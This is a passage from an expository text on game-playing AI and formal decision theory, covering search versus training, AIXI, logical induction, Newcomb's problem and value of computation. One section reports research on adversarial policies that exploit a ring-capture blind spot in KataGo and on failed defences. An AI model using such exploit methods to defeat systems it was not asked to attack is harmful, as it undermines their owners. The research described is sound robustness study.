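so slightly over half of the total should go to training. A program that will play only a few games should rely more on search, and one that will play millions should have more training. This assumes that the trade-off holds outside the range of Jones's experiments, which covered one simple game and searches of up to 512 positions.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

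Later work supports parts of this result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to one of Jones's networks and accurately predicted its strength at larger amounts of search, but this used Jones's data and so doesn't test the trade-off in another game.

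### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The smooth curves above show average results, and a program that does very well on average can still fail badly in a few positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed chess puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5% came after a capture and only 7.4% came after the check that begins the mate. Leela's policy had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%.

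A far more damaging failure appeared in Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses the same kind of training and search as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

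The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely. The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before. More search helps, but very slowly:

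| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Even on fast consumer hardware, ten million simulations take over an hour per move.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method from its games and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

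### Why average strength did not reveal it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. Apparently none of them had found the weakness, which almost never matters in ordinary games.

Suppose the program always loses from the dangerous kind of position, which comes up once in 10,000 games against ordinary opponents. This lowers its average score by at most 0.0001, or about 0.07 Elo. A test would need 25 million games just to bring its standard error down to that size. But an attacker can make the position occur in nearly every game and so lower the program's score by almost a whole point per game. The bound on decision losses uses the largest error in any estimate, rather than the average, because an opponent can look for the positions where the error is largest.

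Self-play also uses the same network for both sides, so when a ring does appear, both sides may fail to attack it correctly, and the game result then provides no correction.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a more specific cause in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. The network may evaluate whether a group is safe by passing information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. He estimated that this would be right over 99.9% of the time, which leaves little pressure to learn a better method. On a ring of stones, the information could travel all the way round, so the network might count the same liberties again. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, that the network's design and too few examples together cause the error.

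### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, 0.08% at first, started from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the usual convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. New attackers beat every version:

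| Defended program | KataGo's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2023 figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI. The rates aren't a direct ranking of the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

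The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The program also beat attackers from earlier rounds nearly every time. But it did not learn a general rule about rings. The new attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender.

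Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker led KataGo to needlessly give away two stones that it couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating earlier board positions. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move but did worse against deeper searches.

The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to convolutional networks, at least as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that both copies evaluate wrongly.

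In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Methods that find varied attacks with less computation might therefore make this defence work. Other options are to train against a population of different opponents or to use methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, as poker programs do. Nobody seems to have shown that either approach protects a top Go program. There also seems to be no later public test of this kind, so it is unclear how well KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 would resist a newly trained attacker.

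## What formal decision theories demand of a finite agent

Formal theories of rational choice mostly assume that an agent has a complete list of possible outcomes, a probability for each, and enough computation to draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. The rules of chess supply such a list, so a chess program only has to estimate which outcome will follow from each move, but someone choosing a career doesn't have one.

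### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of expected-utility theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence and maximised expected utility. One axiom is that if she prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, she also prefers $f$ to $h$.

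The theorem doesn't supply a method for making decisions. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) describes this tradition as treating the agent as a black box, with axioms that concern the pattern of choices and leave open how the agent makes them.

Savage's own example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
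|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Suppose each egg in the omelette adds 1 to the cook's utility, washing the saucer subtracts ½, and she doesn't mind wasting an egg. She should use the bowl if the chance of a rotten egg is below 10%, the saucer if it is between 10% and 50%, and the bin if it is higher.

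The problem is easy because the table leaves out nearly everything, including who will eat the omelette and what else the cook could do with her morning. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world, as opposed to the grand world of everything that could matter to her. The value of a six-egg omelette depends on what happens next, so it is not really a final outcome. A chess program makes the same simplification when it stops searching after eight plies and scores the position as if it were final.

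Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to the grand world, because that would mean choosing one fully detailed policy for the rest of one's life after considering every possible state. He called this ridiculous as a practical demand, and thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan that way.

A small world can also give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Carol thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, and an umbrella is worth 3 to her in the rain and 1 on a dry day. A bet that wins her an umbrella if it rains is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a bet that wins her one if it stays dry is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the small world lists "umbrella" as a single consequence with one value, her choices look like those of someone who thinks the chance of rain is ⅔. Her choices can still satisfy all the axioms, so checking them for consistency won't reveal the mistake.

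Savage discussed this problem but had no general test for whether a small world was a good one. An agent outside a game has to pick a small world before it can calculate anything, and his theory doesn't help it choose. A chess program doesn't have to choose which outcomes to treat as final, because nothing after checkmate affects the result.

### Logical omniscience

Even when the list of outcomes is complete, no finite agent can fully satisfy the probability axioms. They require that a statement that must be true has a probability of 1, and that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. The rules of chess imply either that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw or that it doesn't. A player who is certain of the rules must therefore give "perfect play leads to a draw" a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible grandmaster might give it 0.95, which violates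 the axioms, although nobody can prove whether 0 or 1 is right.

Savage acknowledged this difficulty in a 1967 article. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate the digit to comply with his theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that probabilities should be allowed to change through thinking alone. He called them dynamic probabilities, and in a 1977 paper he used computer chess as his main example. When a chess program raises its estimate of a move from 0.55 to 0.70 between one round of iterative deepening and the next, it has worked out more of what the position already implied, without receiving any new evidence. Good's idea describes this well, but it doesn't specify how far the estimate should move after a given amount of computation.

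In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking weakened the axioms instead. He replaced logical possibility with a standard based on what the person knows, under which a proposition remains possible for her until she knows it is false. She may know both $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$" without having concluded $B$. On this view, the grandmaster's 0.95 is acceptable until someone solves chess.

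The drawback is that the theory requires less of a person who reasons less. She can assign probability 0.6 to "White can force a win" and 0.6 to "Black can force a draw" as long as she hasn't noticed that the two claims conflict.

Chess programmers avoid the problem by grouping positions. Two deterministic programs with fixed search limits will always play the same game from the same position, so the position and their code determine the result. It is still useful to know that the side ahead wins half the games from positions scored +1.00. The probability describes the group, and the program uses it for a single position because working out the actual result would take too long.

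Icard argues more generally that because thinking uses time and energy, a theory of what an agent ought to do should stay close to what the agent can do. AIXI, the most ambitious formal theory of an ideal agent, takes the opposite approach.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for an unknown world. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. AIXI knows nothing about the world beforehand except that some computer program could generate its responses. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at step $t$ as

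$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where the last sum covers every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_{t+m}$, outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1,\dots,o_{t+m}r_{t+m}$. The length of the program in bits is $\ell(q)$.

The alternating maxima and sums are backward induction over the next $m$ steps, with the agent's whole history in place of a state. The final sum, which runs over programs, replaces the known probabilities. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and it drops out once it fails to reproduce what has happened so far. Among the programs that remain, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

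Infinitely many programs always fit the history, but suppose that only two do, and that one is two bits shorter than the other. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when normalised. Action A yields a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise, while action B yields 3 if the longer program is correct and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI takes A. If A then yields nothing, the shorter program is ruled out and AIXI switches to B.

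Ray Solomonoff developed this way of predicting in the 1960s. If the shortest program for the true world is $K$ bits long, the expected squared errors of the predictions add up to at most $K\ln 2$ over all time, whatever actions the agent takes. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693. Errors of any fixed size at every step would eventually add up to more than that, so the predictions have to become accurate.

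AIXI itself is not computable. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no method can identify all of them, so nobody can complete the sum over programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that even endless approximation isn't enough. An ideal is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody may know when it has settled. AIXI in general fails this weaker test for two reasons:

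- Two actions may have exactly equal values. A program that keeps improving its estimates of both may never find out whether they are equal, and can switch between the actions forever.
- With an unlimited future, the usual definition of AIXI's value in effect assumes that the world never stops responding, and this is even harder to check.

Leike and Hutter solved the first problem by accepting any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the second by defining the value recursively, as in the equation for $V(s)$ in chess. The result is limit computable, and they argue that an ideal without this property is useless as a guide to practical research. Perfect chess play easily meets this requirement, because a large enough finite computation would find the best move.

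### Approximating AIXI

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, runs only programs up to $l$ bits long, each for at most $t$ steps before every action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. Choosing the program with the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate, a severe form of the optimiser's curse, so AIXI*tl* accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their own value.

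There are about $2^l$ programs of that length, so each action takes time of order $t\cdot2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, which is only enough for about 12 letters of text, and $t$ is a million, choosing one action takes about $10^{36}$ steps. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 40 billion years to do this.

Veness and colleagues made the formula more practical by replacing both halves of it. They used a version of the tree-search method UCT for planning, and replaced the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a given depth, giving smaller trees more initial weight. Its computing time per step does not grow with the agent's experience.

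The agent started without knowing the rules of the games it played. The table lists the resources it needed for nearly optimal results in five of them.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
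| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeated rock whenever it had just won with rock and otherwise chose at random. Every action earns zero on average against a random choice, but scissors can set up a win in the next round. It loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then repeats rock, which the agent can beat with paper. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, and the agent achieved that. With a simpler planner, which tried each action and then continued at random, it earned 0.20.

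The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues report two main limitations. Their agent does badly in any world that short suffix trees can't predict, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle images or sound. It also doesn't have enough computation to plan far enough ahead to tell when exploring is worthwhile, so they made it take random actions during learning. In noughts and crosses, nearly all its early moves were random.

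Half a million moves is a lot of experience for a game that a program given the rules can solve almost immediately. Veness and colleagues gave up most of AIXI's generality by replacing the set of all programs with suffix trees, but their agent still learned only small problems well. AIXI remains a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

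### A prior that prevents learning

The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for prediction, since changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on total error, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can greatly affect how an agent acts.

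They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and imagine a world $\nu$ that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it. They then mix this world with the ordinary weighted sum of all worlds, $\xi$:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and total reward ranges from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so AIXI gives $\nu$ a probability of about 0.91. Departing from $\pi$ can then be worth at most about 0.09. AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected reward for doing so is above 0.1.

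Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions while AIXI follows $\pi$, so its observations don't change their relative weights. It would have to depart from $\pi$ to find out that nothing terrible happens. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI sticks to this policy and does worse than random guessing.

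The mixture doesn't rule out any world. Every ordinary hypothesis keeps at least a twentieth of its weight, which adds only $\ln 20\approx3$ to the limit on prediction errors. AIXI predicts the results of the actions it takes almost as well as before, but it never learns what the other actions would have done.

The result undermined earlier claims that AIXI was optimal. One claim was that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for each policy there are worlds that reward it and punish all others. Another claim was that AIXI has the highest average reward when simpler worlds are given more weight. But this also depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and there is a language in which doing nothing scores almost as well as any policy can.

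One remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that a similar method, BayesExp, must sometimes take actions that it expects to have extremely bad results. These methods achieve a weaker standard of optimality, which an agent can even meet by falling into a trap, because its poor results are then the best available.

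A defender of AIXI can reply that the agent behaves sensibly given what it believes. Someone who is 91% sure that a button will destroy everything she values shouldn't press it out of curiosity. On this view, the choice of language carries information about the world, and an agent with bad information needs better data. Its designers can provide that data by showing it what happens after other actions.

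The reply is a reasonable defence of AIXI's choices, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a universal prior would remove the need for knowledge of the particular world. Chess programs face a milder version of the problem. Leela's search can neglect a winning move that its policy underrates, but it would eventually try the move, and a bad move in a simulation wastes only computing time.

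### Logical induction

AIXI updates its probabilities with experience, but it works out all the logical consequences of that experience at once. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses the question Good left open of how probabilities should change as an agent works out more consequences. Their algorithm treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true.

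A theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements every day. Traders, programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell contracts at prices set by the algorithm. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays below some fixed amount, counting only outcomes consistent with what the prover has proved so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

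Suppose the contracts for "White can force a win", "Black can force a win" and "perfect play leads to a draw" cost 0.10, 0.05 and 0.75. Once the prover has shown that exactly one is true, a trader can buy all three for 0.90 and be sure of getting 1. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader's profit would grow forever. The prices must therefore become consistent over time, even though nobody has solved chess.

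To set the prices, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one, with a limit on how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. It raises the price of whatever that trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. No trader can profit by buying at a price of 1 or selling at 0. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders have to change continuously with the price.

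Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every price converges, that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, and that the prices of provable statements converge to 1. Prices also reflect patterns before proofs are found. In nim, a trader can use the binary test to identify lost positions quickly, so the price of "this position is lost" would get close to 1 for larger and larger positions long before the prover could work through all the moves. If no fast program can predict the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches the intuitive value of 0.1.

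For chess on ever larger boards, no polynomial-time trader can always determine who wins. A trader could still, like an evaluation function, judge positions by features it can compute quickly, such as material, and the prices would come to reflect any predictive value in those judgements.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It searches for prices by brute force, the number of traders keeps growing, and a good trader may be very far down the list. The guarantees also put no useful limit on how long prices can stay wrong. The price of a draw in ordinary chess will eventually reach 0 or 1, but it can be wrong for any finite number of days first, and a player needs an answer before her clock runs out.

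### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends logical induction from forming beliefs to making a sequence of decisions. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an action and predicts its reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and must follow those whose recommended actions yield at least the predicted reward. The agent must also not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run.

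They show that such an agent can exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis recommends sacrifices and promises an expected score of 0.70, while another recommends solid moves and promises 0.55. The first wins. If its sacrifices score only 0.40, it loses 0.30 each time, and with 3 units of money it can afford about ten attempts. The second hypothesis then takes over, and it breaks even if its promise was accurate.

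This agent doesn't need to know every consequence of its beliefs, or even to have probabilities. If it is offered many bets on remote digits of π, and none of the hypotheses can predict those digits, it learns to value a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 7 at about 0.1. The construction needs only slightly more computation per decision than the hypotheses do.

The guarantee requires an endless series of decisions from which the agent can recover. A chess program can lose ten games while it learns that sacrifices are overrated, but a person choosing a career has few attempts. An agent that tests every promising hypothesis infinitely often will eventually test a disastrous one. BayesExp has the same weakness, and it is hard to see how any agent that must learn everything from experience could avoid it.

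### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities belong in the expected-utility formula. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the \$1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

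The three main theories calculate the probability of an outcome $s$ differently:

- Evidential decision theory uses $P(s\mid a)$, the ordinary probability of $s$ given that the agent takes action $a$. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, so one box is worth 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 = \$11,000. The agent takes one box.
- Causal decision theory uses $P(s\mid \text{do}(a))$, the probability of $s$ if something outside the world set the action to $a$ and left everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. The action can't affect a box that is already full or empty. Whatever the probability that it is full, taking both boxes earns \$1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
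- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, uses $P(s\mid \text{do}(f=a))$, where $f$ is the function that the agent's decision procedure computes. The predictor made her prediction by working out the same function. If its output were "one box", the opaque box would almost certainly be full, so the agent takes one box.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, and a simple evidential calculation counts that evidence against smoking. An agent using causal or functional decision theory ignores the correlation, because neither smoking nor the output of the decision procedure affects the gene.

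### Actions the program will not take

All three theories compare the chosen action with alternatives that the agent doesn't take, and this is difficult for a program that can reason about its own code.

In evidential decision theory, the probability of $s$ given an action $a$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $a$. If a deterministic program can work out that it won't take $a$, this is zero divided by zero. If the program is almost certain that it won't take $a$, the ratio is defined but can be misleading. Suppose a chess program would give up its queen only if a memory fault corrupted its choice. Given that it gives up its queen, the most likely explanation is a fault, so the program predicts that it will lose, even in a position where the sacrifice wins.

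The causal version avoids the division but needs a causal model that specifies the exact point where the action enters from outside. AIXI has such a point by construction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons. A real program, by contrast, runs on hardware inside the world it predicts, and other parts of that world can damage, change or copy it.

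Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a variant that removes the boundary between agent and environment by treating the agent's own actions as part of the sequence to be predicted. Hypotheses that predicted those actions well gain weight, so choosing an action changes what the agent believes about the rest of the world, much as in evidential decision theory. For a very simple world in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, they proved that the agent's predictions never become reliably correct for some sequences of actions.

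Those sequences are not computable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 also removes the failure in deterministic worlds, though this may not work in worlds with chance events. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which can reason about worlds containing agents like itself by consulting a special oracle. A limit-computable version of such an oracle exists, but the theory still sets no bound on how much computation the agent uses.

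Functional decision theory has the hardest version of the problem, because it requires an agent to work out what would follow if a fixed function had a different output from its actual one. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so "if this program outputs 10, the moon is made of cheese" is true whenever the program outputs 5.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe how proofs about its own choices can mislead a program with an obvious choice between \$5 and \$10. The program looks for proofs about what it will get from each option and takes the better one. Suppose it finds a proof of "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing". It then takes the \$5. Because it never takes the \$10, the second half of the statement is true, and the proof contains no error. Such a proof can exist because of a result in logic called Löb's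 theorem. The program can show that if the statement is provable then it is true, and by the theorem this is enough to prove the statement. There is no generally accepted account of the "if" that functional decision theory needs.

A chess program avoids these problems because the rules give the position after every legal move, regardless of which one the program will choose. Like AIXI, the program is not part of the world it models. Its model of the game contains a board and an opponent but not the program's own code, and this omission does little harm in chess.

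The three theories also agree about how to play against an ordinary chess engine. The engine replies to the move on the board, however its opponent chose it. The probability of each reply given a move is therefore the same whether the opponent treats the move as evidence, a cause or the output of a function.

The theories can differ when the opponent is a copy of the agent and both would gain by acting alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so two copies cannot both gain.

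### Whether near-coherence helps

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that even if no finite agent can satisfy the axioms exactly, it is still worth coming close. In work with Glauber De Bona, she defines precise measures of closeness. One is the guaranteed loss that a clever bettor could impose on the agent, relative to the size of the bets.

Suppose a player gives probabilities of 0.4 each to a win, a draw and a loss, which add up to 1.2. If she treats these probabilities as fair prices, she would pay 1.20 for three bets, one on each outcome, that each pay 1 if correct. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she is certain to lose 0.20. The smallest total change that would make her probabilities coherent is also 0.20.

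Now suppose she lowers each probability to 0.35. Her guaranteed loss falls to 0.05, and her accuracy improves whatever the result of the game. Her error, measured as the sum of squared differences from the truth (1 for the actual result and 0 for the others), falls from 0.68 to about 0.67. De Bona and Staffel show more generally that, with suitably matched measures, moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities reduces the guaranteed loss and improves accuracy in every possible case.

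A change that makes her probabilities coherent can also make them less accurate. If she cuts her probability of a draw to 0.2 and leaves the other two alone, her probabilities add up to 1 and nobody can guarantee a profit from her. But if the game is drawn, her error is 0.96 instead of 0.68. Finding the nearest coherent probabilities is easy with three outcomes but can be infeasible with millions of logically connected statements.

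A related result in economics is the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Similarly, in the simple game used earlier to explain search pathology, one level of minimax makes a position's value consistent with the values of the positions that follow it, but also makes mistakes more common.

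An agent can also be coherent and still choose badly. A chess program that scores every unfinished position at ½ is consistent from one move to the next until the game is about to end, but it plays at random until then. AIXI with Leike and Hutter's bad prior satisfies every axiom and can still do worse than random choice. Searching further to remove inconsistencies usually does improve a chess program's play, but the evidence for this comes from game results, because the axioms alone give no way to tell a good evaluation function from a constant one.

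## Deciding when to stop thinking, and judging whole programs

The expected-utility formula doesn't account for the time it takes to apply, so an agent with limited time also needs a way to decide what to examine and when to stop. One approach is to treat each computation as an action and weigh its benefit against the time it takes. But this comparison also takes computation, so some researchers judge whole programs instead of single decisions.

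### The value of a computation

Suppose a program estimates its best move at 0.55 and another move at 0.50. It could search the second move further, which would use time worth 0.002 in expected score. The program assigns probability 0.1 to the search raising its estimate of that move to 0.60, and probability 0.9 to the search lowering it to about 0.489. If the estimate rises, the program switches moves and gains 0.05. If it falls, the program plays the first move, as it would have done without the search. The search has a net value of 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.003, so it is worth doing.

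In general, let $\mu_a$ be the current estimate for action $a$ and $\mu'_a$ the estimate after a computation $c$. The value of the computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c)=E\Big[\max_a \mu'_a\Big]-\max_a\mu_a-\text{cost}(c).$$

The first two terms together are never negative, because a program can always ignore what it has found. They add up to zero when no possible result would change the program's choice. If the search could raise the second move's value to at most 0.54, it would leave the choice unchanged and waste 0.002.

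A computation can be very informative and still barely improve the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs problems in which choosing the most informative computation captures an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Suppose two moves differ in value by 0.0002 and each is equally likely to be better. Finding out which is better provides one bit of information but gains only 0.0001 on average. A search with a 1% chance of finding a move that is 0.5 better provides only about 0.08 bits but gains 0.005 on average.

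*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Ronald Howard with the first mathematical account of the value of information. In 1968 James Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort deliberation takes. Eric Horvitz developed the approach for artificial intelligence in the 1980s, as did Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who used it to control search in Othello.

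### Looking one computation ahead

The formula assumes that the program will act immediately after the computation. This one-step assumption keeps the calculation short, but it fails when two computations could change the choice together but neither could alone.

Suppose a program's current best move is worth 0.65. A sacrifice is worth 0.90 if both possible defences fail and 0.30 otherwise. Each defence works with probability ½, independently of the other, so the sacrifice has an estimated value of 0.45. Checking a defence reduces utility by 0.01. If the program checks one and finds that it fails, the estimate rises to only 0.60, still below 0.65. A one-step calculation therefore gives either check a value of −0.01, and the program stops.

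A better plan is to check one defence and, if it fails, check the other. Both fail a quarter of the time, and the program then gains 0.25, so the average gain is 0.0625. Subtracting an average of 0.015 for the checks leaves a net value of 0.0475.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the best possible rule would stop. In tests with 25 options, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so reducing the penalty for each computation helped it very little. A "blinkered" rule did much better. It considers any number of further computations about a single option, so it would find the plan for checking the sacrifice.

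They also proved a limit on how long an ideal program would think. If learning the exact value of every option would raise expected utility by $G$, and each computation lowers it by $c$, the program performs at most $G/c$ computations on average. Suppose success has utility 1, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either ⅓ or ⅔ of the time, with equal probability. Knowing the second option's success rate would raise expected utility by about 0.083. If each simulation of that option lowers utility by 0.001, the program runs at most 83 simulations on average.

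A particular decision can take much longer than the average. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the program has no more information than it had at the start. If starting was worthwhile, continuing is too, because the time already used doesn't affect the value of the next computation. It can therefore be right for the program to use time worth more than the decision itself.

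Hay and colleagues applied these ideas to Monte Carlo tree search in Go. UCT has no rule for when to stop, and it chooses simulations as if every result counted, although only the move finally played matters. Their program chose which of its own next moves to simulate using an upper bound on the benefit of further simulations, and used UCT deeper in the tree. When the bound fell low enough, it moved and saved the remaining simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against ordinary UCT, a lead of about 100 Elo. The advantage was smaller with very few simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, because the saved simulations helped little on later turns.

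### How chess engines divide their clock

In a timed game, thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later ones. Engines mostly divide their time by simple rules, which take almost no computation to apply.

LCZero's *PR1195*, a page by the Leela Chess Zero project, describes a time manager for Leela that tries to search a tree of the same size at every move and use all its time by the end of the game. Suppose Leela has 120 seconds left with no time added per move, expects 40 more moves, and searches 20,000 positions a second:

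1. It can search 2.4 million more positions, or 60,000 new ones per move.
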